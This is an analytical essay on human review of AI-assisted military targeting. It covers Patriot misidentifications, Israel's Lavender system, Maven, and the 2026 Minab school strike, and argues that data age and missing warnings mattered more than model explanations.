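In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot system's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken shootdowns amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties, which would be an excellent error rate in a test. But they made up 18 percent of the eleven engagements with these missiles and aircraft, because there were so few real missiles to engage.

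John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army for decades, found that operational tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information was not included in the operators' training or procedures. The Army could therefore have disclosed this uncertainty in a display or a briefing. Hawley also criticised training that drilled crews in routine steps and gave them little practice in judging when the system was wrong.

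A note such as "broad match, no other unit reports a missile" might have saved the Tornado by giving the Patriot crew a reason to wait a few more seconds. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed the crew, and people in that position will accept many false positives. The task force asked for more operator involvement and for changes to software, displays and training. That was probably right, since no single line on a screen would have been enough.

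### Lavender

The fullest public account of people reviewing individuals flagged by software is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call that relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 based on how many suspicious characteristics they matched, and at one point it listed as many as 37,000 people. Fortune (2024) repeated these figures but said it could not verify the sources' claims.

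The threshold reportedly varied. One officer told Abraham that the numbers changed all the time because they depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and that a broad definition included police officers and civil defence workers. The officers also said that the system was known to be right about 90 percent of the time. If so, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked. The number could have been higher if somebody lowered the threshold after that rate was measured.

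IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reports that officers did not have to find out why the system had flagged someone or examine the raw intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that officers admitted to spending about 20 seconds on each approval, and that many checked only that the target was a man. In Wolf's terms, they looked for one feature that counted against the flag and ignored the rest.

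The Israeli military disputes this account. According to John, in *Israel is using artificial intelligence to help pick bombing targets in Gaza*, it did not deny that the tool existed but denied using AI to identify suspected terrorists. The military says Lavender's output is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. The Conversation quotes its statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of whether targets meet the legal definitions. Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, cited in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), say such tools are used at a very preliminary stage, before legal advisers and senior intelligence officers study the recommendations in a "target room".

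Later reporting has also questioned the 20-second figure. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, call the account of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Others still accept the original account. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Overton (2026), in *What the film NAZA reveals about Israel's bombing of Gaza*, discusses a documentary with further Israeli military testimony.

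A missing explanation was not the main problem in either version. If officers spent 20 seconds checking for a male voice or name, they would not have read better reasons on the screen. If commanders knew the error rate and accepted it, they approved the strikes with the uncertainty already disclosed to them.

Spending ten minutes reading the file on each of 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, which 20 officers working eight hours a day could finish in 39 days. This estimate leaves out fresh surveillance of each person, but it suggests that lack of time is a weaker excuse than it seems for not reading the files.

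Abraham names several kinds of people whom the system flagged by mistake, including relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with one, and people whose phone had once belonged to one. In the phone case, a list of reasons might have included "device linked to known operative", which would have been faithful to the model but made the mistaken flag more convincing. The date of the last reliable link between the phone and the operative would have been more useful, because it would have given the officer a reason to stop.

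### What Maven's users see

Public descriptions of the American Maven system focus on the data and tools it combines. A Pentagon official quoted by the Arms Control Association said Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into a "common operating picture" of the battlefield. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes users planning strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping in one program, which can suggest targets and uses language models to summarise documents.

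Like the CSIS explainer, these accounts don't mention a confidence score, evidence against a detection, or the date of the data, though officials giving a public talk have little reason to describe such details. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts Maven's accuracy at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Such figures depend on the type of object, the sensor and the weather, so they are a poor guide to any single detection, and newer versions of the software may do better.

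A correct detection can still contribute to a disputed strike, as happened in Syria in 2019. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who says they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

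The software correctly detected a vehicle. A confidence score of 99 percent would have been accurate, and a heatmap over the bonnet would have been faithful, but neither could have shown the commander who was inside. If the men were farm workers, the commander needed a different kind of statement, such as "no information about the occupants", to avoid treating certainty about the vehicle as certainty about the people in it.

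### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and other counts reach 175. The strike led to several of the bills now before Congress.

The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of the compound. A wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and it had its own entrances by early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had a website. A preliminary military inquiry traced the error to an outdated code for the site in Defense Intelligence Agency records, according to Just Security.

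In September, American media reported more of the Pentagon investigators' findings, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) relays in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also cites cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Its headline goes further than its summary, which blames people's reliance on the software as well as old intelligence.

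O'Connor lists "ignored warnings" among the reported causes, but whether disclosure would have helped depends on how the warnings were ignored. If somebody read the 2019 note and went ahead, showing it again might not have helped. The September accounts instead describe a note that sat in a separate system and never reached the people who approved the strike. In that case, one line about it on the screen could have saved the school. An explanation of Maven's reasoning could not have provided that line, because Maven apparently did not have the note.

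Palantir, which makes Maven, has said that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In the September accounts, a spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. That may be a fair description of the contract, but some of the staff believed that the software did check for such flaws, so they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound, which would be an error of omission. Listing the checks that the software does not make would address that misunderstanding.

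Accounts still conflict on whether the software recommended the school. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blame a target list that people had compiled over decades. They say the military mostly used AI to find moving or unknown targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both could be true if Maven drew on the old list and presented an entry from it as a suggestion. That would mislead an operator, because a ten-year-old human judgement would look like a new result from a machine.

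The Pentagon's findings would probably settle the point, but it had not published them by 26 November. Its investigation began in March and included interviews with service members who took part in the strike. Members of Congress demanded the results on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported the same month that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). The public's knowledge of the causes still comes from officials speaking to journalists.

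### High scores from old pictures

Suppose an image classifier had assigned a well-calibrated 97 percent probability to "military facility" for a 2014 picture of the Minab building, which may still have been inside the naval compound at the time. The classifier would have given that picture the same score in 2026.

The operator needs the chance that the building is still military on the day of the strike. If $p$ is the score, $r$ the share of such buildings that turn civilian each year and $t$ the age of the image in years, that chance is roughly

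$$p\,(1-r)^t.$$

The rates in the table are invented, and the score is 97 percent throughout.

| Share turning civilian each year | Image 1 year old | 5 years old | 12 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 86% |
| 3% | 94% | 83% | 67% |
| 5% | 92% | 75% | 52% |

With a twelve-year-old image, the real chance could be anywhere from about 50 to 86 percent. Probably nobody knows $r$ for naval compounds in southern Iran, so any corrected score the software printed would be a guess. The age of the image is known exactly, and an operator who sees it knows to get a newer picture, which in Minab would have shown a football pitch.

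More sources do not necessarily help. A system that combines three databases may raise its confidence because they agree, even if all three copied the same outdated code from one agency. A display that gave only the number of sources would then be misleading. It would have to show when someone last observed military use of the building.

The date of the last observation is easy to confuse with the date of the last edit. An entry that a clerk re-approved last month looks fresh even if nobody has looked at the building since 2014. The observation date should also appear on every target. If it appeared only when the data were too old, users could mistake a blank space for a clean result, as Central Command's staff reportedly did with Maven.

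The reviewers at Minab probably had time to act on it, though they might not have done so. According to Albergotti, people normally look over planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can send an anomaly for a computer comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison at Minab. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. Spending half an hour on image comparison for each would have taken at least 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. That is little work for an operation of that size, but not for an office that has just lost staff.

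If most of a list compiled over decades rests on old images, an age warning on every entry would lose its effect. Sorting entries by how likely each site's use is to have changed would help, since a building at the edge of a compound can change use far more easily than a runway.

Fresh data do not guarantee a correct decision either. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with an American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Operators had followed a car on live drone video for about eight hours and misunderstood what they saw. The data were current, but the operators had nobody to argue for an innocent interpretation.

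### What the records leave out

Investigations begin after deaths, so the public hears about wrong recommendations that people accepted but almost never about those they rejected. The public record would look much the same whether American reviewers had caught fifty mistakes for every one they missed or had caught none.

There are also hardly any strikes without Maven to compare within the same war. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to a Reuters report cited by Hudson (2026) in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. The best alternative is to compare the years before and after the software's introduction, as Shabibi did for Somalia, where Maven's algorithms arrived in December 2017. Shabibi found no evidence that they reduced civilian harm, and harm rose. But the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that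 year, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the rules.

Nearly all of these accounts come from people with something to protect. Palantir sells the system. Officers who blame software divert attention from commanders, and former officials who blame human list-makers protect a programme that some of them helped to build. The Israeli officers who described Lavender and the American officials who described the Minab findings were unnamed, and the Israeli military was answering an accusation of unlawful killing. Fogarty's investigation is more useful than any of these accounts because he had the ship's tapes. Kahn and colleagues, writing 38 years later, still repeated a version of events that the tapes do not support.

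For Maven, the equivalent of those tapes would be a log of what each reviewer saw and did. The number of strikes its algorithms assisted is still classified, and some logs may not exist. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, asked about a man who died in the American strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024. The military replied that it could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning.
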